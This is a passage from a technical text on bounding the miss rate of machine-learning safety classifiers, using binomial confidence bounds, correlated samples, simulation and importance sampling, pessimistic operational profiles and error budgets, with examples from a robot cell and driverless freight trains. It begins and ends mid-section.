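κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 74%, so κ is only 0.47. Manalu and colleagues used κ to choose a program for grading answers. The language model they selected reached 0.96 against human judgement, while a combination of several models reached 0.54. If κ is low in the cell, the engineers should first look at the 80 disputed entries. Reviewers may, for example, be judging "more than half hidden" at different moments of an entry, and a more precise criterion would fix that.

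Known incidents provide an independent test if the engineers keep them out of the earlier steps. Suppose investigators have attributed 12 near misses to posture or concealment, and the procedure labels 5 of them typical. If the procedure's detection rate were 90%, a result this bad would occur less than once in 200 tries. However, incidents are not a random sample. Many are on record because the classifier missed someone, so they are a particularly hard test for scores that rely on the classifier's uncertainty.

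The classifier can miss typical cases too, such as an upright technician in good light, so a miss on the typical side does not by itself prove that the split is wrong. The engineers should check whether the missed entry met a written corner-case condition that tagging and review failed to catch. If it did, the entry was sorted wrongly, and they should look for others like it, including among entries the classifier got right. If it met none, it stays on the typical side of the frozen version.

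## Measuring the error rate on corner cases from few samples

The engineers of the automated cell ran 10,000 typical demands but only 200 corner cases, because corner cases take longer to stage and rarely appear in recordings. Yet the corner cases can matter more for the safety claim. If they made up 2% of real demands, they would cause about four times as many misses as all typical demands together. Chance also affects their measured miss rate more. Five extra misses would raise it by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points for typical demands.

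### From a miss rate to an upper bound

Forty misses in 200 demands give a point estimate of 20%, but the true rate may well be higher. A classifier that misses 23% of such demands in the long run would miss 40 or fewer in about 18% of 200-demand tests. A point estimate is too low roughly half the time, so a safety claim needs an upper confidence bound, which the true rate is unlikely to exceed.

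The exact binomial bound, or Clopper-Pearson bound, treats every demand as an independent trial with the same probability of a miss. For k misses in n demands, the upper bound u is the solution of

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i demands out of n. The left side is the probability of k misses or fewer if the true rate were u. With α = 0.05, any rate above u would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(1 − α, k + 1, n − k) returns u.

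| Test result | Point estimate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 misses in 10,000 typical demands | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 40 misses in 200 corner cases | 20% | 25% |
| 10 misses in 50 corner cases of one kind | 20% | 32% |
| No misses in 200 corner cases | 0% | 1.5% |

The third row shows the drawback of calculating a separate figure for each condition. The bound also applies only to demands like those in the test, and only if the engineers did not choose the test demands because the classifier had failed on them.

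Some methods use more information than the number of misses. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, use the score that a classifier compares with its threshold. They assume that the scores of a class follow a normal distribution, put confidence limits on its mean and spread, and calculate how much of the distribution could lie on the wrong side of the threshold. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate. In a simulation with 200 test points, the measured failure rate was 3% and the bound was 7.3%. In another, the bound fell from 12.3% with 150 points to 7.9% with 300.

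For the same numbers of errors, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence would be 5.8% in the first simulation, and 10.2% and 8.0% in the second. The two methods handle confidence differently, but assuming a normal distribution brought no clear gain at these sample sizes. The assumption can also be wrong. When Günther and Liggesmeyer applied the method to breast-cancer data, the scores of malignant samples passed a normality test, but those of benign samples did not. Corner-case scores in the cell would probably fail too, because the scores for people crouching in good light and people behind a pallet are likely to form separate groups.

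### How many demands a low rate takes

If the classifier misses nobody, the equation shrinks to (1 − u)ⁿ = α, which gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − u)

For a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, n is 2,995, so the engineers would need about 3,000 corner-case demands without a miss. If they allow one miss, they need about 4,740 demands, and if they allow two, about 6,300. At ten minutes per staged entry, even the shortest of these tests takes 500 hours.

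A good classifier can fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still miss someone at least once in 26% of tests with 2,995 demands. Engineers who want a reasonable chance of passing have to plan a longer test that tolerates a few misses.

Engineers also have to fix the number of demands in advance. Kaindl and Kramer propose a loop in which engineers retrain a model with additional data until its error bound is low enough. Each round is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose five successive versions all have a true miss rate of 0.001, and the engineers test each on 2,995 fresh demands. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing without a miss, so the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Reusing the same demands is worse, because the engineers may have adapted the model to them.

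### Frames from the same event

The binomial bound assumes independent demands. Suppose the 200 corner cases were in fact 200 video frames from 20 entries, with ten frames each. If the classifier misses a technician in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next. The within-event correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if one frame's result has no bearing on the others, and 1 if all frames of an event always have the same result. With m frames per event, n frames carry about as much information as

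n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

independent ones. For ρ = 0.5, this is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36. The miss rate is still 20%, but if the engineers put the effective sample size into the binomial formula, the upper bound rises from 25% to about 34%.

More frames from the same entries hardly help. With 100 frames per entry instead of ten, the 2,000 frames would be equivalent to about 40 independent ones. Adding twenty entries with ten frames each would instead raise the equivalent number of independent frames to 73.

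Engineers can estimate ρ from how much the miss rate varies between events. With an average miss rate of 20% and ten frames per event, the standard deviation between events would be about 13 percentage points if the frames were independent, and about 30 points if ρ were 0.5. Twenty events allow only a rough estimate, so a cautious assessor may count events instead of frames. Four missed entries in 20 give an upper bound of 40%. Counting entries also measures how often the classifier misses a person completely, which is the rate that matters. A classifier that misses 20% of frames might still detect everyone at some point during each entry, or it might miss one person in five completely.

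Separate entries can also be correlated. If five actors stage 40 entries each and the correlation ρ between entries by the same actor is only 0.1, the 200 entries measure the error rate about as precisely as 41 independent ones. Adding actors would help more than adding entries per actor.

### Where more corner cases can come from

Staged tests use the real camera and the real cell, so they need the fewest assumptions. But actors may crawl where there is space and stay in view, while a technician looking for a dropped bolt does neither. The engineers should therefore draw positions, postures and lighting at random from their written conditions. They can also stage some ordinary entries and compare the classifier's scores with its scores on real recordings of ordinary entries. If the scores differ, the staging is affecting the result.

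Simulation can produce thousands of entries overnight. Before counting them, engineers need to know whether the classifier fails on the same scenes in the simulator as in reality. Suppose they rebuild 100 staged entries in the simulator, and the classifier misses 20 of the real entries and 20 of the simulated ones. The rates match, but this could be a coincidence, so the engineers also need to count the scenes where the two results differ.

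They can then combine both sources:

real miss rate ≈ simulated rate over many scenes + (real rate − simulated rate on the 100 pairs)

With the 100 real entries alone, the standard error of the miss rate is 4.0 percentage points. If the two versions disagree on 4 scenes, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 points. If they disagree on 24 scenes, it is about 4.9 points, which is worse than using no simulator. At a miss rate of 20%, this way of using simulation improves the estimate only if the versions disagree on fewer than 16% of scenes. The comparison has to include every condition for which the engineers want to use simulated results, because a simulator that reproduces crouching people well may render steam badly.

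In synthetic images, where a program adds a person, fog or an object to a photograph, the editing can leave traces that make a person harder or easier to detect. Engineers can check for this by editing typical scenes in the same way. If the classifier misses 0.1% of upright technicians in real images and 3% of pasted-in ones, the editing causes most of the misses in the edited images. Variants of one photograph also form a cluster. With a correlation of 0.5 within clusters, a thousand images made from 20 photographs provide about as much information as 39 independent images.

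Results on artificial conditions may not carry over to real ones. Schmidt and colleagues' density score flagged real photographs of bad weather and night as unfamiliar far more reliably than it flagged images with computer-generated fog. Other differences between the datasets may explain part of this gap, but the gap is still a reason to check artificial fog against real fog before relying on it.

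Importance sampling addresses a different difficulty, that even a simulator wastes most of its time on scenes that the classifier handles well. The engineers sample difficult scenes more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. With the operational profile p(x), the test distribution q(x) and the error indicator e(x), the estimated failure probability is

(1/n) · Σᵢ e(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

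If crawling technicians make up 0.1% of real entries and 50% of simulated ones, each miss among them counts as 0.002 of a miss. The test must include every kind of scene that can occur, and p(x), the real probability of each scene, must be estimated from evidence about the site. If the real share of crawling technicians is ten times higher than assumed, their contribution to the estimated error rate is ten times too low.

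Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends using this reweighting with a simulation model that engineers have validated. In his runway-detection example, a targeted search placed 57.2% of its samples in regions where the system fails, compared with 0.6% for ordinary random sampling. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, almost identical to the estimate from random sampling. This agreement is good evidence for the reweighting but not for the simulator, because both estimates depend on the same model of operation.

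Without the correction, results from a targeted search are a poor guide to the failure rate in use. Dietterich also describes AdvSim, a program that changes the movements of other road users until a driving system performs badly. It increased collisions by 376%, and retraining on the difficult cases reduced them. He notes that the collision rate in such scenarios is much higher than in normal driving.

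### A hazard rate for driverless freight trains

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a calculation of this kind to get from test images to a hazard rate. They consider freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h on the open European network with no staff on board. The hazard is that the obstacle detector reports a clear track when something is on it. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, set the limit at 10⁻⁷ such events per hour, the upper end of the SIL 3 range. They justify this limit by arguing that a freight train's collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train's.

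The proposed detector has three modules, each with two camera channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although two differently trained networks are also an option. A module reports an obstacle if either channel sees one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. Peleska and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, that the channels fail independently, and that the train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. The hazard rate is then

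(2/24) · 0.04⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is almost 300 times below the limit. A single module would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (Gleirscher and colleagues gave 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the same inputs, but the later figure fits them.) The full model also includes sensor and voter faults, which Gleirscher and colleagues found to have no significant effect. On this basis, Peleska and colleagues conclude that such a detector can already meet the SIL 3 hazard rate with cameras alone.

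They describe two tests to show that a trained network misses no more than about 4% of obstacles. The first counts errors and adds a margin from the normal distribution. For 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, it needs 367,702 images, a sample large enough that the result is close to the exact binomial bound. The hazard rate limit does not require this much precision, since under the same assumptions a miss rate of about 10% per channel would still meet it.

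Peleska and colleagues think the main weakness of this test is its assumption that the images are independent. The network may process obstacles that look different to people in much the same way, so a large test set can leave parts of the network untested. Their second test therefore divides the possible images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually turned into the other without ever changing the network's output. Images that the network misclassifies are in separate classes from those it classifies correctly.

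The engineers test images in batches, each large enough to include every known class at least once. Finding the batch size is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect a complete set. The worked example assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once. This gives 55 combinations, each with three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms. Covering all classes takes 52,617 images on average, and in simulated draws 90,000 were always enough. Five batches of 90,000 make 450,000 images. With an assumed miss rate of 2%, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 2.1%.

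The same test gives an upper limit on the probability of a class that nobody has found. A class that made up one image in 10,000 should have appeared in every batch, but one that made up one in 100,000 could be absent from a batch. Peleska and colleagues take one in 100,000 as the upper limit and consider it acceptable. This is reasonable for one network, since a class that rare has about a 1% chance of being absent from all 450,000 images, provided that the images are a random sample of what trains encounter.

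The classes and error rates in this example are fictitious because no public collection of railway obstacles existed at the time, so the figures illustrate the method rather than the performance of a real detector. The team tested its method for finding classes on a network for handwritten digits. It also notes that under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as a defence against random hardware faults, so certification would also need ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, and ISO 21448.

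### When every channel finds the same obstacle hard

The large safety margin depends on the channels failing independently. Peleska and colleagues propose checking this by marking the pixels essential to each channel's answer, then using a chi-squared test to look for a statistical link between the two sets. If there is a link, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object on grey ballast at dusk. A test over all images may also overlook a link that exists in only a few of them.

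A small share of difficult obstacles is enough to invalidate the result. Suppose each channel misses 50% of obstacles in 1% of encounters and about 3.5% in the rest, for an average that is still 4%. Within each group, the channels fail independently.

| Design | Hazard rate if all obstacles are equally hard | Hazard rate if 1% are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
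| Two modules | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Three modules | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |

With three modules, the hazard rate is now 130 times above the limit instead of 300 times below it. The first statistical test would not reveal the problem, because it measures the average miss rate of one channel, which has not changed. To meet the limit, such difficult obstacles would have to appear in fewer than about one in 13,000 encounters, or less than once every 18 years for a train with two encounters a day.

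An obstacle that no channel recognises is worse still. If one encounter in 100,000 were of this kind, the rate that Peleska and colleagues accept for an unknown class, the hazard rate would be 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that such obstacles are rare enough to meet the limit would take about 2.5 million independent, representative encounters without one. Weather that blinds every camera is less of a concern in this design, because the sensors are supposed to detect it and stop the train. Peleska and colleagues also suggest adding radar or lidar, which could help detect objects that are hard to see on any camera.

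The fused detector therefore meets the SIL 3 hazard rate only if rare obstacles do not cause several channels to fail at once. Engineers can test this by running all six channels on the same rare obstacles and counting how often they all fail together. Among 200 obstacles that each channel misses half the time, about three joint misses are likely. If each channel missed only 4% of the obstacles and the channels failed independently, even one joint miss would be extremely unlikely. A database without such obstacles would produce no joint misses in either case, however many images it contained.

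## Building a pessimistic operational scenario

The classifier in the automated cell misses 0.1% of typical demands and 20% of corner cases. How often it would miss someone in use depends on the proportion of real demands that are corner cases. Engineers rarely know this proportion well, because their records cover few demands and it can change later. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists linking probabilities measured on a dataset to those in the real environment as an open challenge. Dietterich warns that the error can become arbitrarily large if most inputs in operation are ones that the training data cover poorly.

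Engineers can check the safety claim against a pessimistic scenario, an assumed operational profile that is deliberately worse than the recorded average. Its share of corner cases is at least the largest share consistent with the evidence. If the claim holds under this scenario, it also holds under every milder profile, so engineers don't need to know the exact share of corner cases.

### Mixing typical and corner-case errors

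With s as the corner-case share, the overall miss probability is

P(miss) = (1 − s) · e(typical) + s · e(corner)

The average training error has the same form, but there s was a share of training examples. Rearranging the formula gives

P(miss) = e(typical) + s · [e(corner) − e(typical)]

The miss probability is linear in the share of corner cases. In the cell, the slope is 0.199, so each additional percentage point of corner cases adds about 0.2 percentage points to the miss probability. As long as the classifier does worse on corner cases than on typical demands, the worst case is the largest share the engineers allow for, and they don't need to examine smaller shares.

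The share of corner cases matters most when a classifier is very good on typical demands. If the share rises from 1% to 10%, the miss probability in the cell rises sevenfold, from 0.3% to 2.1%. In tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, the driving model SimLingo failed on 20.7% of ordinary routes and 45% of routes with something new. The same change in share would raise its overall failure rate only from 20.9% to 23.1%. Improving a classifier on typical demands alone therefore makes its overall performance depend more on the share, which is hard to measure.

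### Several groups, or thousands

A single rate for all corner cases assumes that their composition stays the same. The classifier discussed earlier misses 10% of people in a low posture and 30% of concealed people, or 20% on average. If corner cases make up 10% of real demands, the overall miss probability is 2.1% at that average rate, but 3.1% if all the corner cases involve concealment and 1.1% if they all involve a low posture.

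With several groups, the formula becomes

P(miss) = Σᵢ sᵢ · eᵢ

where the shares sᵢ add up to 1 and include the typical demands. The engineers set an upper limit for each share. They find the worst case by giving the group with the highest miss rate as large a share as its limit allows, then doing the same for the next group until the shares add up to 1. Suppose concealed people can make up at most 4% of demands, people in a low posture at most 8%, and both together at most 10%. The worst case is then 4% concealed, 6% in a low posture and 90% typical, with a miss probability of 1.9%.

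Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take this division much further. They split the whole input space into small regions and compute the same weighted sum over all of them. The method has four steps:

1. Choose regions so small that all inputs in a region should have the same correct label. This relies on the observation that images with different labels lie at least a certain distance apart.
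2. Estimate how likely operation is to produce an input from each region, by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Generate random variations within each region and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each region's error rate by its probability, add up the results and calculate an upper bound.

The main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Its inputs are points in a square, divided into 250 × 250 regions. The average error rate over all regions is 0.30%. Weighting by the operational profile raises it to 0.49%, because most errors occur near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most frequent. On the MNIST handwritten digits, weighting lowered the estimate considerably.

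The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the team compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested only a sample of regions.

This model is weak on corner cases because its second step assumes that the collected data represent operation. Dong and colleagues point out that this may not hold, since developers often collect balanced training data so that the classifier does well on every class. They suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile during operation. Until this is done, a region from which nobody has collected data gets a weight near zero, however badly the classifier does there. The upper bound does not account for this problem, because it is also calculated on the assumption that the data are representative. In the example, it is 0.4899%, only slightly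 above the estimate of 0.4891%.

A second concern is how the model labels regions that contain no data. It assigns each one the label that the classifier itself gives most often there, so a region in which the classifier is consistently wrong would appear to have no errors. This may partly explain why the estimate of 0.49% is so far below the ordinary test error of 1.8%, although Dong and colleagues attribute the low error rate within regions to the classifier's robustness.

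Engineers can still build a pessimistic scenario from the regions by keeping the measured error rates and shifting weight towards the worst regions, within limits they can justify. Without such limits, all the weight would end up on a region where the classifier is always wrong.

### Finding the corner-case share

The plant's own log can give a misleading share of corner cases, because the formula uses their share of demands on the safety function, and the log can also include entries where there was no demand. In the pooled recordings from similar cells, 100 of 10,000 entries, or 1%, are corner cases. In most of the entries, staff had already switched off the robot, so the safety function had nothing to do. Suppose that only 100 of the entries were demands and that 5 of these were corner cases. The share in the formula is then 5%. If corner cases made up only 1% of demands, five or more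 would occur by chance in about one in 300 sets of 100 demands.

We have good reasons to expect this difference. A technician standing upright in the middle of the cell is easy for her colleagues to see, so they are unlikely to switch the robot on. If she is lying behind a pallet, they may think the cell is empty and restart it. The pallet can also hide her from the camera, so it can both create the demand and make it hard to recognise. Likewise, someone who faints or trips inside the cell can't leave before the robot starts. Planned visits follow a procedure that starts with cutting the power, so they account for many typical entries but few demands.

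Time of day can have a similar effect. Suppose low sun shines into the camera for one hour on 60 mornings a year, or 0.7% of all hours. If half of all unplanned repairs start in that hour of the day, because the early shift finds faults that arose overnight, then about 8% of all unplanned repairs start in low sun.

When low sun lasts for an hour, every demand in that hour is a corner case. The annual average share of corner cases is still the right input for measures such as the average probability of failure on demand, but it does not describe the risk to someone who enters during that hour. A second entry ten minutes later is not an independent chance of detection, because the sun has hardly moved. Steam from a leaking valve or dirt on the lens has the same effect and may last until someone notices it.

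When the conditions that cause corner cases persist across demands, the estimate of how often corner cases occur also becomes less certain. For 5 corner cases in 100 independent demands, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 10%. If three of the five came from the same foggy lens in the same week, the demands were not independent and the true bound is higher.

Driving experiments also measure how often corner cases occur, but this frequency is different from the corner-case share. In *survAIval* (2023), one person drives a simulated car using only what a neural network has recognised, and a safety driver intervenes to prevent collisions. With a deliberately poorly trained network, a corner case occurred every 3.34 km on average. This distance depends on the network as well as on the traffic. According to *A-Eye*, which uses the same approach, adding corner cases to the training data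 made new ones less frequent. Taking the share from such an experiment would count the classifier's weakness twice, in s and in e(corner), so the share has to come from the written criteria.

### Three degrees of pessimism

Suppose the 100 demands came from ten plants, with ten from each, and three of the five corner cases occurred in one plant, a foundry. This gives the engineers several shares to choose from:

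| Basis for the share | Corner-case share | Overall miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| All logged entries | 1% | 0.3% |
| Recorded demands | 5% | 1.1% |
| Upper confidence bound | 10% | 2.1% |
| Worst plant on record | 30% | 6.1% |
| Corner cases only | 100% | 20% |

The first two rows are averages. The other three are degrees of pessimism.

**The upper confidence bound** has a clear statistical meaning. Two assessors with the same record will get the same number, and the bound moves closer to the estimate as more data arrive, which gives the plant a reason to keep good records. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies the same principle to the error rate. In its example, a single measured value separates two classes, and the calculation replaces each class's estimated parameters with confidence limits chosen to make the error large. Such a bound covers only the uncertainty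 from a limited sample, not a change in operation.

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to account for the remaining doubt. Zhao and colleagues use it for the failure probability itself. The assessor states only what she can justify, such as being 90% sure that a value lies below some limit, and the method assumes the worst distribution consistent with this statement.

The same reasoning applies to the corner-case share. If the assessor is 90% sure that the share is at most 10%, the worst assumption is a 90% chance that it is exactly 10% and a 10% chance that it is 100%. The average share is then 19%, and the expected miss probability is 3.9%. More than half of this comes from the 10% chance that the share is 100%. Further tests of the classifier would not reduce that part much, but evidence that the share cannot reach 100% would.

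**The worst credible site or season** covers changes that have already happened somewhere and has a physical explanation that people can check. The foundry has more steam and clutter than the other plants, and a plant that later installs a steam line may come to resemble it. This is probably the most useful scenario for a classifier sold to many customers, since the average over all customers matters little to the people who work in the foundry.

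The worst of ten small samples will look bad partly by chance. If the five corner cases were spread at random over the 100 demands, one of the ten plants would have three or more of them about once in 15 times. Such a result suggests a real difference but is far from proving one, so the argument must also rest partly on the physical explanation. People can also disagree about what counts as "credible", so engineers should name the worst site or season before they see how the classifier performs there.

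**Corner cases only** does not require knowing the share. It describes the hour of low sun, and it applies to a new plant with no records. It is the easiest scenario to test because the corner-case test set already represents it.

*A-Eye* makes good use of such a test set by comparing three networks on 21 safety-critical corner cases. The network trained with corner cases recognised pedestrians better than one trained on the natural mix of scenes and one trained on scenes with more pedestrians. This comparison does not depend on how common the 21 situations are. But the set is too small to support an absolute claim, because even 21 independent demands without a miss would leave an upper bound of 13% on the probability of a miss.

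The argument against this scenario is that no plant operates this way all year. It treats a condition that occurs once in a thousand demands the same as one that occurs every week, so the estimated miss probability doesn't improve when the plant makes corner cases rarer, for example by clearing away pallets. The scenario is also not the mathematical worst case. If all corner cases involved concealed people, the miss probability would be 30%, and an even narrower group could push it higher.

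For the cell, the upper bound of 10% is a reasonable basis for a claim about the whole group of plants, but the foundry needs its own figure. The test with only corner cases is best for comparing classifiers and deciding what should happen while a bad condition lasts.

### When worst cases pile up

Critics of pessimistic scenarios object that any safety function looks unusable once engineers combine enough worst cases. In the cell, this takes only three assumptions. The foundry recorded 3 corner cases in 10 demands, and the engineers use the upper bound on that share, 61%. They then assume that all corner cases involve concealed people, and that the miss rate in that group is at its upper bound of 38% instead of 30%. The overall miss probability is then 23%, more than the 20% for a plant where every demand is a corner case of the usual mix.

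Such a number does not help engineers choose between designs, because even a much better classifier might fail against it. Its meaning is also unclear, because nobody has stated how likely the share, the mix and the miss rate are to be this bad together. People who receive a few such figures may stop taking the scenarios seriously.

The objection to combining worst cases is weaker when they have a common cause. A burst pipe can bring a technician into the cell in a hurry, fill it with steam and make her slip. Combining high values for the share, the level of concealment and the number of people on the floor is then realistic, because one event causes all three. The engineers should therefore explain what would make two bad values occur together. Otherwise, it is better to present them as separate scenarios.

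Statistical uncertainty needs different treatment. Two separate 95% bounds guarantee only 90% joint confidence, because either one can fail. Engineers who want 95% overall can use a 97.5% bound for each. For the cell, these bounds are about 11% for the share and 26% for the corner-case miss rate. If the typical miss rate is treated as known, they give an upper bound of about 3% on the overall miss probability, with at least 95% confidence. This is still cautious, since the true value can exceed 3% only if at least one bound fails, and even then a low value of the other quantity would often compensate.

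In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) split the confidence this way for a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The detector's chance of recognising the obstacle changes with distance, so they divide the distance into ranges and calculate a confidence interval for each. With ten ranges and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval would need a confidence of 99.5%.

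They then widen each interval, because an average for a range can hide differences within it. A detector that recognises an obstacle 70% of the time between 20 and 40 metres may manage 90% at the near end and only 50% at the far end. A fitted curve provides an estimate of this difference δ, and the interval becomes

[lower limit − δ, upper limit + δ]

Finally, a program calculates the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision that any detection probabilities within these intervals allow.

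The team tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 measurements of the detector at a constant speed and used them to predict how safe the braking system would be. They then ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 metres at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 of the runs. The full method's prediction included the true probability of avoiding a crash for every width of range they tried, while predictions from simple averages never did. Confidence intervals without the widening worked only when the ranges were narrow.

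The experiment supports using intervals instead of averages, but it also shows why the intervals can be wide. Narrow ranges contain fewer measurements, which widens the confidence intervals, while broad ranges need more widening to account for the differences within them. Cleaveland and colleagues concede that their bounds are quite conservative for broad ranges. Engineers who divide corner cases into groups face the same trade-off, because a few broad groups hide differences and many narrow ones leave too few demands in each.

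Cleaveland and colleagues multiply δ by a factor between 0 and 1 so that users can adjust the pessimism. In a simplified simulation, the prediction still included the true value with a factor of 0.7. They could check this because they had programmed the true detection probabilities. In the cell, nobody knows the true values, so engineers would need to justify a smaller factor with data they did not use to build the model.

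These models give a pessimistic estimate of how well the detector works at each distance, which corresponds to e(corner) in the mixture formula, but they do not cover the corner-case share. The obstacle in the CARLA test was always a red Toyota Prius, so an engineer who expects grey cars in fog would have to measure the detector on those too and decide how often they occur.

### Planning tests for a profile that may change

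The choice of scenario also affects how engineers should divide their test effort. The usual calculation for failure-free tests requires each kind of demand to appear in the test in the same proportion as in operation. For example, the primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to handle 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate what such a test can support if the operational profile differs from the one tested.

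Suppose class i makes up a share pᵢ of real demands and the engineers have run nᵢ tests from it without any failure. An upper bound on the overall failure probability at confidence 1 − α is then approximately

ln(1/α) · maxᵢ (pᵢ / nᵢ)

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3. The class with the fewest tests relative to its share determines the bound, and testing any other class more does not lower it.

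In their example, the system passes 3,000 tests from five classes, with only 6 tests from the rarest class. If that class makes up 0.2% of real demands, as it does in the test, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 0.001. If its real share is 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040, even though the system is no less reliable. Six successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 39% on that class, and the class now makes up a larger share of demands.

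Running 300 extra tests on the rare class, 10% more than the original total, limits the worst increase in the bound to a factor of 2.3 instead of 40. The bound still rises because another class could also be more frequent than expected. With 300 extra tests for every class, 50% more in total, the original bound holds even if the share of any class is ten percentage points higher than expected.

The formula applies only to tests without a failure, so it cannot be used for the cell's present classifier. If a future version recognised everyone in the same 10,000 typical demands and 200 corner cases, the formula would apply. Corner cases make up 2% of this test. If they made up the same share of real demands, the upper bound on the miss probability would be 0.03%. At the pessimistic share of 10%, it would be 0.15%, five times as high.

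Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this as a loss of relevant tests. In a profile with 10% corner cases, 200 corner cases can be matched with only 1,800 typical demands, so the test counts as 2,000 demands and the other 8,200 typical ones add nothing to the claim. To use all 10,000 typical demands, the engineers would need about 1,100 corner cases. Staging the missing 900 at ten minutes each would take 150 hours.

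## Recomputing the error budget

If corner cases make up 10% of demands, the classifier in the automated cell misses about 2.1% of all demands. Its error budget is 0.1%, so the rest of the safety function would have to catch most of these misses. The number it must catch depends on the budget, which engineers derive from the failure probability they can tolerate for the whole function.

### Dividing the target

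Engineers usually divide the target with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazardous event back to the failures that could cause it. The failure probabilities add up when any one failure is enough (an OR gate) and multiply when several have to coincide (an AND gate), but multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent.

In the cell, the hazardous event is that the robot keeps its power while someone is inside. This happens if the camera, computer, controller or contactor fails, or if the classifier misses the person and nothing else intercepts the miss. Suppose the designers tolerate a failure probability of 0.002 per demand for the complete function. They might divide it like this:

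| Cause | Allotted probability per demand |
|---|---|
| Random hardware failures | 0.0008 |
| Classifier misses that nothing intercepts | 0.001 |
| Reserve | 0.0002 |
| Faults in conventional software | No number; the designers follow prescribed development methods |

Moving probability between rows would not solve the problem, because even with perfect hardware and no reserve, the error budget could rise only to 0.002. That is about a tenth of the classifier's miss probability when 10% of cases are corner cases.

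In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe similarly divide the SIL 1 limit of 0.1 into 0.05 for hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. Half of the algorithm's share, 0.025, covers misclassification, calculated with pessimistic confidence limits. The other half covers the chance that the true values lie outside those limits.

When the error budget is small, including statistical doubt in it requires much more testing. A 95% confidence bound leaves a 5% chance of being wrong, which is 50 times the cell's error budget. If the engineers reserved 0.0001 for this doubt, they would need 99.99% confidence that the miss probability is below 0.0009. That would take about 10,200 test demands without a miss, compared with about 3,000 for a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence. The cell's engineers therefore state their confidence separately from the error budget.

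### The required catch rate

The required catch rate is the fraction of classifier misses that the rest of the safety function must intercept. With B as the error budget and c as the catch rate, the misses that get through must satisfy

(1 − c) · P(miss) ≤ B

which gives

c ≥ 1 − B / P(miss)

For the cell, B is 0.001:

| Corner-case share | Corner-case miss rate | Overall miss probability | Required catch rate | Misses that may get through |
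|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.00299 | 67% | 1 in 3 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.0209 | 95% | 1 in 21 |
| 10% | 25% (upper bound) | 0.0259 | 96% | 1 in 26 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.2 | 99.5% | 1 in 200 |

When catch rates are near 100%, a small difference between them can mean a large relative difference in the number of misses. Replacing the measured corner-case miss rate with its upper bound raises the required catch rate by only one percentage point, but it cuts the number of misses allowed by about a fifth. Raising the share of corner cases from 10% to 100% cuts that number to about a tenth.

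At a 10% share, corner cases account for 96% of all misses. A second device that intercepted every miss on typical demands and none on corner cases would have a catch rate of only 4%. Engineers therefore have to measure the catch rate mainly on corner cases that the classifier misses. Even if the device intercepts every miss in the test, they would need 8 misses to show the required catch rate with 95% confidence at a 1% share, 62 at a 10% share and 598 if all demands are corner cases. The cell's test set contains 40 corner-case misses, which is too few to show a 95% catch rate with that confidence, even if the device intercepted all of them.

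Even in a plant without corner cases, the rest of the safety function would have to intercept some misses. The measured miss rate on typical demands is 0.1%, which uses the whole budget, and its upper bound is 0.17%. At that bound, the rest of the safety function would have to intercept 41% of misses.

### Which errors are worth reducing

Better training could reduce either error rate. If the engineers can afford only one improvement, the corner-case share determines which one lowers the total more:

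| Improvement | Miss probability at a 1% share | Miss probability at a 10% share | Required catch rate at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0030 | 0.0209 | 95.2% |
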